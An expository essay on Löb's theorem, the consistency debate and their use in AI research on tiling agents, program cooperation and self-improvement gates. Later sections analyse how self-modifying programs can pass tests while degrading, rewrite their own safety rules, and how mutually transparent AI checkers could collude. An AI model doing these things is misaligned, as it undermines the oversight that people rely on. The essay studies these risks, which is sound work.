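The theorem applies to every consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic and has a mechanically checkable list of axioms. Adding G to PA as an axiom therefore does not make the theory complete, because the enlarged theory has a new Gödel sentence.

G is the liar sentence with "provable" in place of "true". The liar sentence leads to a contradiction because it has to be either true or not true, and each implies the other. G avoids the contradiction because it can be true without being provable. PA leaves G undecided, but every sentence of arithmetic can still be either true or false.

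### Löb's theorem

If PA proved □G → G, it would be inconsistent. Combined with G → not □G, this would give □G → not □G, so PA would prove "not □G", and therefore G. So PA does not prove "if G has a proof, then G". How many other sentences have the same problem?

Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a more agreeable sentence, H, for which PA proves H ↔ □H. It is the counterpart of Kripke's truth-teller, which can be true or false without any inconsistency, so one might expect PA to leave H undecided. In fact PA proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains that this answer follows at once from Löb's theorem:

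If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

The proof starts with any sentence P and uses Gödel's construction to get a sentence K that is equivalent in PA to "if K has a proof, then P". Replacing "has a proof" with "is true" and P with "snow is green" turns K into Curry's sentence. If PA proves □P → P, then it proves every line below. *What If Turing Had Preceded Gödel?* (2024) gives the same argument for any theory that meets the derivability conditions and can represent every computable function.

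1. □P → P, by supposition.
2. K ↔ (□K → P), by the construction of K.
3. □(K → (□K → P)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □K → □(□K → P), from line 3 by D2.
5. □K → (□□K → □P), from line 4 by D2.
6. □K → □□K, by D3.
7. □K → □P, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □K → P, from lines 7 and 1.
9. K, from lines 8 and 2.
10. □K, from line 9 by D1.
11. P, from lines 8 and 10.

Line 5 yields □P only when we have both □K and □□K. The proof uses closure at line 6, where D3 gives □□K from □K. It uses the supposition only at line 8. Curry's argument reaches "snow is green" because the truth schema provides the equivalent of line 1 for every sentence. PA proves line 1 for only some sentences, so the same reasoning produces a theorem instead of a paradox.

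The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial. If PA proves P, then it proves every conditional of the form "if X, then P", including □P → P. Together with Löb's theorem, this means that PA proves "if P has a proof, then P" for exactly those sentences P that it already proves, where the conditional is of no use. If PA proves only truths, which hardly anyone doubts, the conditional is true for every P.

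Löb's theorem limits what PA can prove about its own proofs, and Löb also showed that PA can prove a version of this theorem about itself, □(□P → P) → □P.

### The second incompleteness theorem

Let P be the sentence 0 = 1. PA refutes 0 = 1, so □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in PA to "not □(0 = 1)". This is the standard consistency sentence, Con(PA), which states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1. If PA proved Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. Hence if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), which is the second incompleteness theorem for PA. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* gives this derivation. Gödel stated the theorem in 1931 but only sketched a proof (Kurahashi 2019, *A note on derivability conditions*).

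The same failure applies to every claim that a sentence has no proof. PA proves that if 0 = 1 had a proof, every sentence would have one, since anything follows from a contradiction. So if PA proved "not □P" for any sentence P, it would also prove Con(PA). A consistent PA therefore never proves "not □P" for any P, although it does prove □P for every P that it proves.

We can add Con(PA) as an axiom, but the resulting theory does not prove its own consistency sentence, and neither does the theory we get by repeating the step. These theories resemble Tarski's ladder of languages, since each one proves the consistency of the one below. PA gives up self-endorsement, which is one of the ways out that the box with the inverter left open. Its language is unrestricted and its definition of proof is exact.

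The theorem depends on what □ means. Suppose we count p as a proof of a sentence only if no earlier proof establishes the negation. Logicians call this Rosser provability. In a consistent theory, the same sentences have proofs under this definition, but many theories can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in this sense. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the revised □ does not satisfy all the derivability conditions. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* (2018) takes Löb's conditions as necessary for a formula to express provability at all, but notes that the philosopher Michael Detlefsen rejects this. Rosser consistency, which means that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof, gives little assurance that a theory is consistent anyway. Even some inconsistent theories have it, because their first proof of "not 0 = 1" comes before their first proof of 0 = 1.

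### One sentence or an infinite list

PA's inability to prove □P → P comes from the word "some" in "some number codes a proof of P". For any particular number n, PA does prove

if n codes a proof of P, then P.

For each specific number n, PA proves the conditional "if n codes a PA proof of P, then P." If n codes such a proof, PA proves P, and the conditional follows. If it does not, PA confirms this by calculation, and the conditional holds vacuously. But PA does not in general prove the single statement that covers every n at once. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, credits Gödel with noticing this contrast and adds that even a weak theory proves that PA proves each of the individual conditionals.

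Consistency can likewise be stated as a single sentence about every number, Con(PA), or as an infinite list of sentences, the consistency scheme: "0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", "1 does not code a proof of 0 = 1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves each sentence on the list by calculation, but it does not prove Con(PA).

The logician Sergei Artemov thinks most people have drawn the wrong conclusion from this. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026), a survey of recent work, argues that the list captures what Hilbert meant by consistency and that the single sentence does not. For Hilbert, a theory was consistent if no actual derivation, a finite sequence of formulas, ended in a contradiction. But PA's "every x" ranges over the objects in any structure that satisfies the axioms, and some of these structures contain extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest. Since PA does not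 prove Con(PA), some such structure has an extra object that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1", although no finite derivation corresponds to that object. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is stronger than consistency, and that its unprovability does not show that consistency is unprovable.

Nobody can write out a proof for each item on an infinite list, so Artemov has to say what counts as proving the list. He rightly requires more than the existence of a proof for each item. Every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, so PA proves each instance by calculation, but that alone gives no reason to think that PA can prove that it proves them all. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, uses this example to concede that proving each instance really does differ from proving that every instance is provable.

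Artemov's answer is the selector proof, which has two parts. The selector is a program s that takes n and returns a proof of the nth sentence on the list. Every loop in the program has a limit fixed in advance, so it always finishes. The verifier is an ordinary finite proof in PA that s succeeds for every n.

A simple example starts with PA, adds Con(PA), then adds the consistency sentence of the resulting theory, and so on through all the finite stages. Let U be the union of these theories. Any derivation in U is finite, so it uses axioms from only finitely many stages and is already a derivation in some stage, say the tenth. The consistency sentence of the tenth stage is an axiom of U, so U proves that this derivation does not end in 0 = 1. The same method works for every derivation in U, and PA can prove that it does. Yet by the second incompleteness theorem, U does not prove Con(U) if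 U is consistent.

For PA itself, the selector has to work harder. Given a derivation d, it does the following:

1. It finds a limit on how complicated the formulas in d are, measured by how often "every" and "some" alternate.
2. It writes down a truth predicate for formulas up to that limit, one of the partial ones that Tarski's theorem allows.
3. It writes a PA proof that every line of d is true in this sense, because the axioms are and the rules of logic preserve it.
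4. It adds that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, and so is not a line of d.

The truth predicate changes with d, and no single one works for every derivation, so the steps do not combine into a proof of Con(PA). But PA does prove that the recipe always returns a correct proof. Grobner extends the method to set theory and to any theory that can use a similar program to produce a consistency proof for each finite set of its axioms.

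### How much the selector proof shows

A much simpler selector also works. Given n, it checks whether n codes a proof of 0 = 1. If not, it returns the calculation that shows this. If so, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector extends the proof coded by n into a proof of "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". PA can verify that this program always succeeds, and the argument doesn't assume that PA is consistent. Heck points out that the same reasoning works for inconsistent theories, such as PA with 0 = 1 as an extra axiom. An inconsistent theory may therefore prove that it proves every item on its consistency list.

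Gadsby showed that a theory T has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when a weak base theory proves "if T is consistent, then W is consistent". When W is T, this becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent", which is trivially true. When T is PA and W is PA plus Con(PA), the condition fails, so PA has no selector proof of W's consistency, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire noticed independently. The method therefore does not make every true statement about all numbers provable in PA. It is useful for comparing theories, and Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov have used it to show that certain extensions of PA are consistent if PA is.

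Artemov rejects the trivial selector as "gerrymandered". On his account, a consistency proof needs an informal mathematical argument first, and the formal version in PA only certifies that the argument uses no assumptions from outside PA. Unlike the trivial selector, the argument from partial truth predicates gives a reason why no derivation ends in 0 = 1. He adds that defenders of the traditional view rely on informal judgement too, since nothing in the formalism explains why Con(PA), and not Rosser's variant, expresses consistency. The reply is fair, but if inconsistent theories can also prove the formal theorem, then the case for consistency rests entirely on the informal argument, which someone who doubts PA's axioms has no reason to accept.

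The standard view is that the sentence Con(PA) is what matters. Chow (2019) explains why in *Forward*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, replying to an earlier version of Artemov's proof. Con(PA) was designed so that any proof of PA's consistency that is finitary in Hilbert's sense could be turned into a formal proof of Con(PA) in PA. If PA is consistent, no such formal proof exists, so there is no finitary proof of its consistency either. Chow thinks it is tenable to count a scheme as proved when each instance has a finitary proof, but does not think the idea is new. Chow thinks most logicians have resisted it because a scheme with infinitely many instances does not look like a finitary object.

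Extra objects in unintended structures are a weak reason for treating consistency as a special case. They affect every statement about all numbers, including the theorem that there is no largest prime, which mathematicians still express as a single sentence. The two formulations of consistency are also close. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) himself expresses "every sentence in the consistency scheme is true" as one sentence of arithmetic and proves in PA that it is equivalent to Con(PA). The scheme is weaker than Con(PA) only without the assertion, in the language of PA, that all its sentences are true.

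Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, has a better argument, from mathematical practice. PA has no single sentence for "complete induction holds for every formula", since it cannot quantify over formulas in that way. Textbooks still treat complete induction as provable in PA, because a recipe yields a proof for each formula. He asks why consistency should not count as provable on the same basis. One can answer that complete induction has to be proved by a recipe because no single sentence expresses it, whereas PA does have a single sentence for consistency and does not prove it.

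Both sides accept the same theorems, which locate the boundary quite exactly. For any finite set of its own axioms and any single formula, PA proves that if the formula follows from those axioms, it is true. So if a selector's proofs all draw on one finite set of axioms, PA can combine them into an ordinary proof about every number. Artemov calls such selector proofs compact, and the second incompleteness theorem rules out a compact proof of PA's consistency. His selector needs more and more induction axioms as derivations get more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* likewise limits the theorem to what a theory can formally derive, and notes that many theories have perfectly good consistency proofs by other means.

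Artemov expects his result to remove a supposed logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. A selector would let such a system certify any derivation it already has. But as Grobner notes, selectors provide no general way to infer P from □P, and an agent needs one to rely on proofs it has not yet seen.

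## An agent that must trust a successor that reasons as it does

Suppose an agent acts only on what it can prove and wants to hand its work to an improved version of itself. It has to rely in advance on proofs the new version has yet to find, so it needs the general step from □P to P that Peano arithmetic lacks.

The agent here is embedded, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that traditional models of rational action put the agent outside its environment, where it never needs to reason about itself. For an embedded agent, both a successor and the agent's own later self are objects in the environment.

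Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) gave the problem its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* and refined it at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An agent tiles if, under its decision rule, it approves building a very similar agent with similar goals, which approves building another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

### The missing step

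Take a program, A, that runs the heater in a greenhouse. Its goal, G, is that the greenhouse never freezes. A can adjust the heater, or it can install another program, B, to take over. It reasons in a theory T, which consists of Peano arithmetic and some true axioms about heaters, weather and programs. Its criterion of action is:

A does b only if T proves (A does b → G).

B has the same goal and the same criterion. An observation here is a proof in T that some action achieves the goal, and A's reasoning about B's proofs is meta-observation. To keep the argument short, suppose A knows that B will always find some action that meets the criterion. A then reasons as follows:

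1. To install B, A needs a proof in T of "A installs B → G".
2. A reads B's code and proves that B will do some action c, and that B does c only if T proves (B does c → G).
3. So T proves that if A installs B, then for some c, B does c and □(B does c → G).
4. To get from there to G, A needs □(B does c → G) → (B does c → G).
5. A does not know which action B will choose, so it needs line 4 for every c.

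Line 4 applies the principle "whatever my successor proves is true" to one sentence. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 4 only for actions c for which T already proves (B does c → G). If T proved line 4 for every c, it would prove that the greenhouse stays warm whatever B does, and B's criterion would permit B to switch off the heater in a hard frost. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

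A can still approve B if it works out for itself what B will do and proves that the action is safe, but then B saves it no work. A can also require B to submit every proof for inspection, since Peano arithmetic justifies relying on any specific proof that A has, but then A must keep checking for as long as B operates. A faces the same problem even if it stays in charge and has to choose again tomorrow, because it needs line 4 to rely on its own later choice.

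Unlimited trust would cause a different problem. Suppose another program has the goal of eventually planting a seed, and could somehow assume that whatever it proves later is true. On Monday it considers waiting. On Tuesday it will either plant the seed or wait, and it will wait only if it has proved that the seed will be planted eventually. The program concludes that the seed will be planted either way, so it may wait on Monday. It reasons the same way every day after that and never plants the seed. This is the procrastination paradox, and any repair of the obstacle has to avoid it.

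### Successors with weaker theories

One repair follows Tarski's hierarchy of languages. Let T₀ be the theory T, and form T₁ by adding every sentence "if T₀ proves P, then P". Form T₂ from T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, because T₅ contains every sentence "if T₄ proves P, then P", as line 4 requires. That successor can approve one that reasons in T₃. After five handovers, the program in charge reasons in T₀ and cannot approve a successor.

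Each successor may be faster and know more about greenhouses, but it has to reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. Starting with a stronger theory only delays the point at which the agents run out of weaker ones. Even if the first agent's theory combines all the finite levels, its successor has to use one of them, say the millionth, and each later successor has to use a lower one.

### A parameter that counts down

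Benya Fallenstein's repair, known as parametric polymorphism, lets every generation use the same theory. It adds to T a new symbol, κ, for some whole number that the axioms do not specify. Call the enlarged theory K. For every formula P(κ), K has the axiom:

if κ > 0 and K proves P(κ), then P(κ − 1).

The criterion also changes, so that a program acts only if K proves that the greenhouse will stay above freezing for the next κ days after the action. When A considers installing B, it knows that B will act only on a proof of κ safe days, from which the axiom lets A infer κ − 1 safe days. A can check the day of the handover itself, which makes κ days in all. So A may install B, B may install a program like itself, and the chain can go on forever without loss of logical strength.

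Löb's theorem doesn't make K inconsistent, because κ drops by one each time K relies on its own proofs. We can also see from outside K that it is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms do nothing, so everything K proves is true for κ = 0. That makes the new axioms true for κ = 1, where they only yield claims about κ = 0. So everything K proves is also true for κ = 1, then for κ = 2, and so on.

It follows that the greenhouse stays warm for any finite number of days. A cannot prove this. Its theory is also true when κ is 0, so A cannot even prove that κ is greater than 0. The scheme works only for goals that are met as long as nothing goes wrong. It does not let the seed-planting program wait, because the argument for waiting fails when κ is 0. This avoids the paradox, but it also prevents the program from leaving the planting to a successor that would do it.

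### Comparing the successor with oneself

A short forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, gets a similar result without a new symbol. Its agent, X, plays a game that it can lose but not win. X accepts Y as a successor if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose within n steps, then neither can Y.

X accepts itself, since "if X is safe for n steps, then X is safe for n steps" is trivial. It also accepts any program that Peano arithmetic proves will never lose. If Peano arithmetic is sound, X itself never loses. By construction, X cannot lose in one step, so Y, which X has accepted, cannot lose in one step either. Since X makes one safe move and then hands over to Y, X cannot lose in two steps. Then Y cannot lose in two steps, X cannot lose in three, and so on.

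The chain continues without loss here too, because X never has to prove that its successor is safe, only that it is no worse than X. But the argument for X's safety takes place outside the theory, and at every step it assumes that what Peano arithmetic proved about Y is true. A person who already trusts arithmetic can trust X, but X has no proof that it will never lose.

Assumptions about the environment can also help. Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that certain proof-based agents tile if they can prove some basic, convenient properties of their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) adapts the proof to causal graphs, which are diagrams of what influences what, and shows that graphs with a specific structure have these properties. The result gives no guarantee for agents in environments that lack them.

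### Two programs that cooperate because of Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent in the tiling problem from trusting a program like itself, leads two such programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. If the players choose once and know nothing about each other, the standard advice is to defect.

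Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate, but if their texts differ by even one space, both defect. FairBot's choice depends on the other program's behaviour instead of its text. It cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that the other program cooperates with it.

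When two FairBots play each other, each seems to wait for a proof about the other. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, presents the solution to this circularity, found by a group that included Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let E be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves E. Then it also proves that each FairBot cooperates with the other.
2. Each FairBot searches through all proofs, so each finds the one it needs and cooperates. That makes E true.
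3. Lines 1 and 2 are elementary reasoning about two short programs, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. So it proves □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves E.
5. So the proofs exist, both searches succeed, and both FairBots cooperate.

E is like Henkin's sentence, and Peano arithmetic proves both. The greenhouse program needed □P → P for sentences that might be false, with no independent grounds for it. For the FairBots, □E → E holds because a proof of E makes them do what E describes.

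FairBot is also safe from exploitation. It cooperates only when it has found a proof that the other program cooperates, and as long as Peano arithmetic proves only truths about what programs do, the other program will cooperate.

### How long the proofs have to be

FairBot has no time limit, so it searches forever against a program that always defects. Andrew Critch gave a version that stops. With limit k, it checks only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if none of them shows that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this program DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation".

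Löb's theorem does not apply directly, since it places no limit on the length of a proof. In 2019 Critch proved a bounded version. Here □ₘP means "P has a proof of at most m symbols", and P(k) is a sentence about the number k. Roughly, if the theory proves that □ₘP(k) → P(k) for all large enough k, where the limit m grows fast enough with k, then it proves P(k) for all large enough k. For two copies of DupocBot, P(k) is "both copies with limit k cooperate".

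The size of k matters because each step in the proof of Löb's theorem makes the proofs longer. A proof that another proof exists has symbols of its own, which must also fit within the limit. A single proof covers every large k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k. The number of digits grows much more slowly than k itself (a million has only seven), so the proof that the programs need eventually fits within k symbols.

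Nobody has worked out how large the limit must be for realistic programs to cooperate. Levine lists as an open problem how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P that is k symbols long. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would let a programmer calculate how large a limit to set. For two actual copies of the program, Levine first asks for a proof that a specific formal system satisfies the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires. Judging by the name, this means that the limit must outgrow the added length and that the theory must itself prove this. Levine then asks for a threshold from "the repaired cooperation argument", which implies that the original route from the theorem to cooperation had a gap. As a first step, someone could program the search in a weak formal system for two given agents and record the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

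Earlier work by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell used an unspecified extension of Peano arithmetic that had to satisfy a list of efficiency conditions. Duclaux and colleagues use one specific system, Peano arithmetic with two symbols for the actions, and measure proof length in symbols. They prove that two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large, and the result has been checked with the proof checker Lean. Some other match-ups still depend on open questions about proof length. When a search for a proof fails, there is always a proof that it failed, but that proof may be longer than k symbols, so a program with the same limit may not find it.

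They also show that DupocBot defects against its mirror image, CupodBot, while CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. The two action symbols play exactly the same role in the formal system, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. Swapping them in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, so the two programs do opposite things when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

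By the same symmetry, two copies of CupodBot both defect when k is large, even though they cooperate by default. Löb's theorem guarantees whichever outcome the programs try to prove, so its effect here depends entirely on how they are written.

The guarantee also depends on reading the right code. Duclaux and colleagues consider programs that have only partial information about each other. If each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything, so both defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two AI systems are supposed to check each other's work, mutual cooperation may be collusion against the people who rely on the checks, so a designer may prefer to limit what each system can learn about the other.

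### A gate that approves every good update and no bad one

The tiling agents use proofs to decide which successors to accept. A program that improves itself could instead submit each update to an automatic gate, such as a test suite or a second program that reviews code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, October 2026) proves that no such gate can be both sound (approving only real improvements) and complete (approving all of them).

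The proof reuses the box with the inverter. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p scores 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a candidate update q that uses its own text to run the gate on itself, then prints 0 if the gate approves it and 1 if the gate rejects it. So the gate either approves q when q scores 0 and is no improvement on p, or rejects q when q scores 1 and is an improvement.

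The theorem assumes that the gate is a program that always reaches a verdict, while the candidates may run for any length of time and may run the gate itself. It also assumes that the score depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and that some programs score higher than others. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a gate that judges single updates, this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no program can decide any nontrivial property of what programs do. Their second theorem goes further. It covers a searcher that only has to find one improvement, if there is one, among the updates a generator proposes, and it shows that the searcher must sometimes fail even if it can study the generator's code.

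Letting the gate toss coins does not help. If a randomised gate always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program can go through all the possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict. That program is the kind of gate the theorem excludes. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to find, but it still exists. The theorem does not apply to a human reviewer, who is not a program of this kind.

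A gate can require each update to come with a proof that it is an improvement, as in Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself only when it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. If the proof system is sound, such a gate accepts only real improvements, but it also rejects infinitely many of them. Showing that q improves on p requires showing that p never prints 1, and no sound proof system proves every true statement of that kind.

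A time limit makes both properties possible for a less ambitious score. If a program counts as successful only when it prints 1 within T steps, and the gate considers only a fixed number of proposals, the gate can run them all. The self-defeating candidate causes no problem because running the gate takes more than T steps, so the candidate times out.

But the gate now judges speed along with correctness. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which each one raises the score under the time limit while making the program worse. Here is their construction for six tasks:

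| Version | Right within the time limit | Right but too slow | Wrong | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The gate checks only the second column, so it approves every update even as the last column falls from 6 to 3. No candidate refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss, but they leave open how fast a program could drift if its updates adapted to the schedule.

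### Approximate trust over a limited horizon

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) proposes getting past the Löbian obstacle by accepting a limit of this kind. It describes a program that uses Kleene's theorem to obtain its own source code, simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result, and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same. The program needs only "approximate successor trust" over the same T steps, not a proof of its own soundness or its successor's.

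The construction assumes that the program can recover its complete source code, and that its evaluation and modification procedures always finish. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current language models can fully recover their own weights, the numbers set during training. They also do not quantify how accurate the approximate trust must be, or how errors add up over a long chain of successors. The chain can continue indefinitely, but only a test result passes from one version to the next, and the six-task example shows that steady decline can accompany a long run of good test results.

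Zhang and colleagues prove that a program of this type can reach any source code through a series of modifications, so it can change any safety rule in its own code. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything, so it shows only what such a program could do. A stricter evaluator might keep a safety rule in place for a long time. But the evaluator is also part of the code, so they conclude that a rule that must never change has to be enforced from outside, by hardware or by people.

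### Evidence instead of proof

Many researchers think the tiling model uses the wrong standard for trust. People often trust successors without proof that everything those successors believe is true. A retiring surgeon, for example, judges a replacement by training and results. Programmers also routinely prove useful facts about real programs. No general method can decide such facts for every program, but the programs on which methods fail are rarely ones people want to run. On this view, the Löbian obstacle arises only because the model's agent accepts nothing less than proof.

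Current practice fits the critics' view. Zhang and colleagues report that the builders of self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites the code around a language model, relies on external benchmarks to tell whether a change is an improvement. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates the long-term value of a change from the performance of its descendants.

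Defenders of the model reply that ordinary evidence is too weak for very long chains. If a system modifies itself a billion times, and each modification has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ruining its goals, we should expect about a thousand ruinous modifications. Even if the chance is one in a billion, the probability that every modification goes well is only about 37 percent. No surgeon's record supports confidence at that level, and the defenders know of no way to reach it except formally verified proof.

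The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that a ruinous modification stays in place. If someone outside the system can notice the damage and undo it, a much higher failure rate is tolerable. A designer can also avoid most of the handovers that matter by letting the system improve everything except the part that approves changes. That would limit how much the system can improve, which some people would count as an advantage. A system that relies on proof also still depends on evidence. The greenhouse program's proofs rest on axioms about heaters and weather, and if those are false, it may prove that the greenhouse is safe and still let it freeze.

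The stronger defence is that the obstacle concerns what a reasoner can consistently believe about its own reasoning, and replacing proof with evidence does not by itself settle this. An agent that relies on tests still needs some reason to think that its successor will read test results sensibly. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not stop agents that reason with probabilities from tiling, but he did not show that they do. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

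## Players who know what they know

In the standard model of knowledge in game theory, a player knows that whatever she knows is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove the same about what it proves. The player also knows what she knows and what she doesn't, so the model assumes closure under self-observation outright. The economist Robert Aumann brought the model into game theory with *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976).

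### States, events and cells

The model starts with a set Ω of states. A state settles every fact that matters, including what each player knows. An event is any set of states, so "it is raining" is the set of states in which it rains. Each player has a partition of Ω, a division into cells that cover it without overlapping. At a state ω, a player cannot tell which state in her cell, Π(ω), is the true one. She knows an event E if E holds throughout that cell:

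K(E) = the set of all states ω for which Π(ω) lies inside E.

Here, a player's observation is her knowledge of an event. Closure follows from the definition of K, because "she knows E" is the set K(E), which is itself an event, so we can apply K again to get "she knows that she knows E".

Every state is in its own cell, so if a player knows E, then E is true. Positive introspection means that if she knows E, she knows that she knows it. If Π(ω) lies inside E, she knows E at every state in Π(ω), because all those states have the same cell. K(E) then holds throughout her cell, so she knows K(E). Negative introspection means that if she does not know E, she knows that she does not know it. If Π(ω) does not lie inside E, she does not know E at any state in Π(ω), so she knows that she does not know it. Peano arithmetic has a counterpart of positive introspection in D3, but if it is consistent,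 it never proves that a sentence has no proof.

Ann guards a warehouse from a back office. There may be a fire, a leak, or a quiet night. A fire sets off a bell, while a leak makes no sound she can hear. The middle column of the table gives her partition. In the last column, Ann still hears the bell but never draws a conclusion from silence.

| True state | What Ann considers possible | The same, if she ignores silence |
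|---|---|---|
| fire | fire | fire |
| leak | leak, quiet | fire, leak, quiet |
| quiet | leak, quiet | fire, leak, quiet |

On a quiet night, the Ann in the middle column does not know that there is a fire, and she knows that she does not, because she would not know it in either of the states she considers possible. The Ann in the last column doesn't know that there is a fire either, but she considers the fire state possible, and in that state she would know. So she does not know that she does not know, and negative introspection fails. Positive introspection still holds, because in the fire state she considers no other state possible. She does not make the inference "if there were a fire, I would know; I don't know; so there is no fire", whose second premise is a meta-observation.

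The sets in the last column overlap, so they do not form a partition. Dov Samet showed that this is typical of agents who are ignorant of their own ignorance, and he extended the famous theorem in Aumann's paper to them. The theorem is that if two people start with the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then the updated probabilities are equal. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on.

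The proof for partitions is short. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann gives the event probability p and Bob gives it q. Then there is a set M of states that is a union of cells of Ann's partition and also a union of cells of Bob's, and in every state in M, Ann's probability is p and Bob's is q. The probability of the event given M is an average of its probabilities given each of Ann's cells in M, so it is p. The same argument with Bob's cells shows that it is q, so p = q.

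### Why there is no liar here

This model has no liar, which would be an event L that holds exactly when Ann does not know L. If there were such an event, K(L) would be everything outside L. But K(L) also lies inside L, because what Ann knows is true, so K(L) would be empty and L would be all of Ω. Ann knows Ω at every state, because her cell always lies inside it, so K(L) could not be empty.

This result is harmless because the model doesn't guarantee that L exists. A sentence can contain its own name, but an event is just a set of states, which must be fixed before K can be applied to it. In the terms of Lawvere's theorem, there are too few states to name every event, since a set always has more subsets than members. Löb's theorem doesn't apply for a similar reason, because its proof needs a sentence equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then P", and the model need not contain a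 corresponding event.

The protection disappears if knowledge applies to sentences, as Richard Montague showed in 1963 for languages that include arithmetic. In such languages, Gödel's construction yields a sentence D equivalent to "nobody knows D". Suppose the theory proves that known sentences are true, and suppose people know every sentence it proves. If someone knows D, then D is true, so nobody knows it. Hence nobody knows D, which is what D states. The theory has therefore proved D, so people know D, which is a contradiction.

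The partition model avoids this by ignoring wording, which makes it less realistic. Two sentences that are true in the same states express the same event, so in the model anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 knows every theorem of arithmetic.

### Do the players know the model?

When we calculate whether Ann knows that Bob knows something, we use Bob's partition. *Interactive and Common Knowledge of Information Partitions* raises the question of whether Ann must know that partition too. Aumann argued in 1976 that we can assume the partitions are common knowledge without losing generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. If Ann is unsure whether Bob can hear the bell, we should split each state into one where he can and one where he can't.

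But one can then ask whether the players know the enlarged model, and whether that takes a further model. Aumann tried to end this regress in notes from 1989, which became *Interactive epistemology I* (1999). He forms sentences from basic facts using "not", "and", "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that", and defines a state as a consistent list of sentences to which no other can be added without contradiction. Two states are in the same cell of Bob's partition if he knows the same things in both. To know how Bob's knowledge operator works, Ann only has to understand the words "Bob knows that", which she must already understand to consider the sentences at all. Aumann concludes that everyone also knows the partitions.

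Heifetz accepts the point about the operator in *How canonical is the canonical model?* (1999) but rejects the step to partitions. Suppose there is one basic fact, and Ann and Bob each have an endless string of 0s and 1s. Ann's first digit is 1 if she knows whether the fact holds. Her second is 1 if she knows Bob's first digit, her third is 1 if she knows his second, and so on. Bob's string is defined the same way, and both players know their own strings. Every sentence is finite, so its truth depends on finitely many digits.

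Suppose we also tell Ann whether the digits of Bob's string that she cannot see eventually settle on a single value. Her cells get smaller, so she knows more. But no sentence changes its truth value, because no finite number of digits decides whether an endless string settles. The sentences therefore do not determine the partitions, and Heifetz shows that as many pairs of partitions fit them as there are sets of real numbers. Treating one pair as common knowledge is a substantive assumption that the modeler adds from outside.

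### Beliefs about beliefs, all the way up

The construction does work for probabilities. In the 1960s John Harsanyi proposed describing everything about a player, including her beliefs about other players' beliefs, with a single item called her type. Mertens and Zamir (1985) formalized this idea in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information*.

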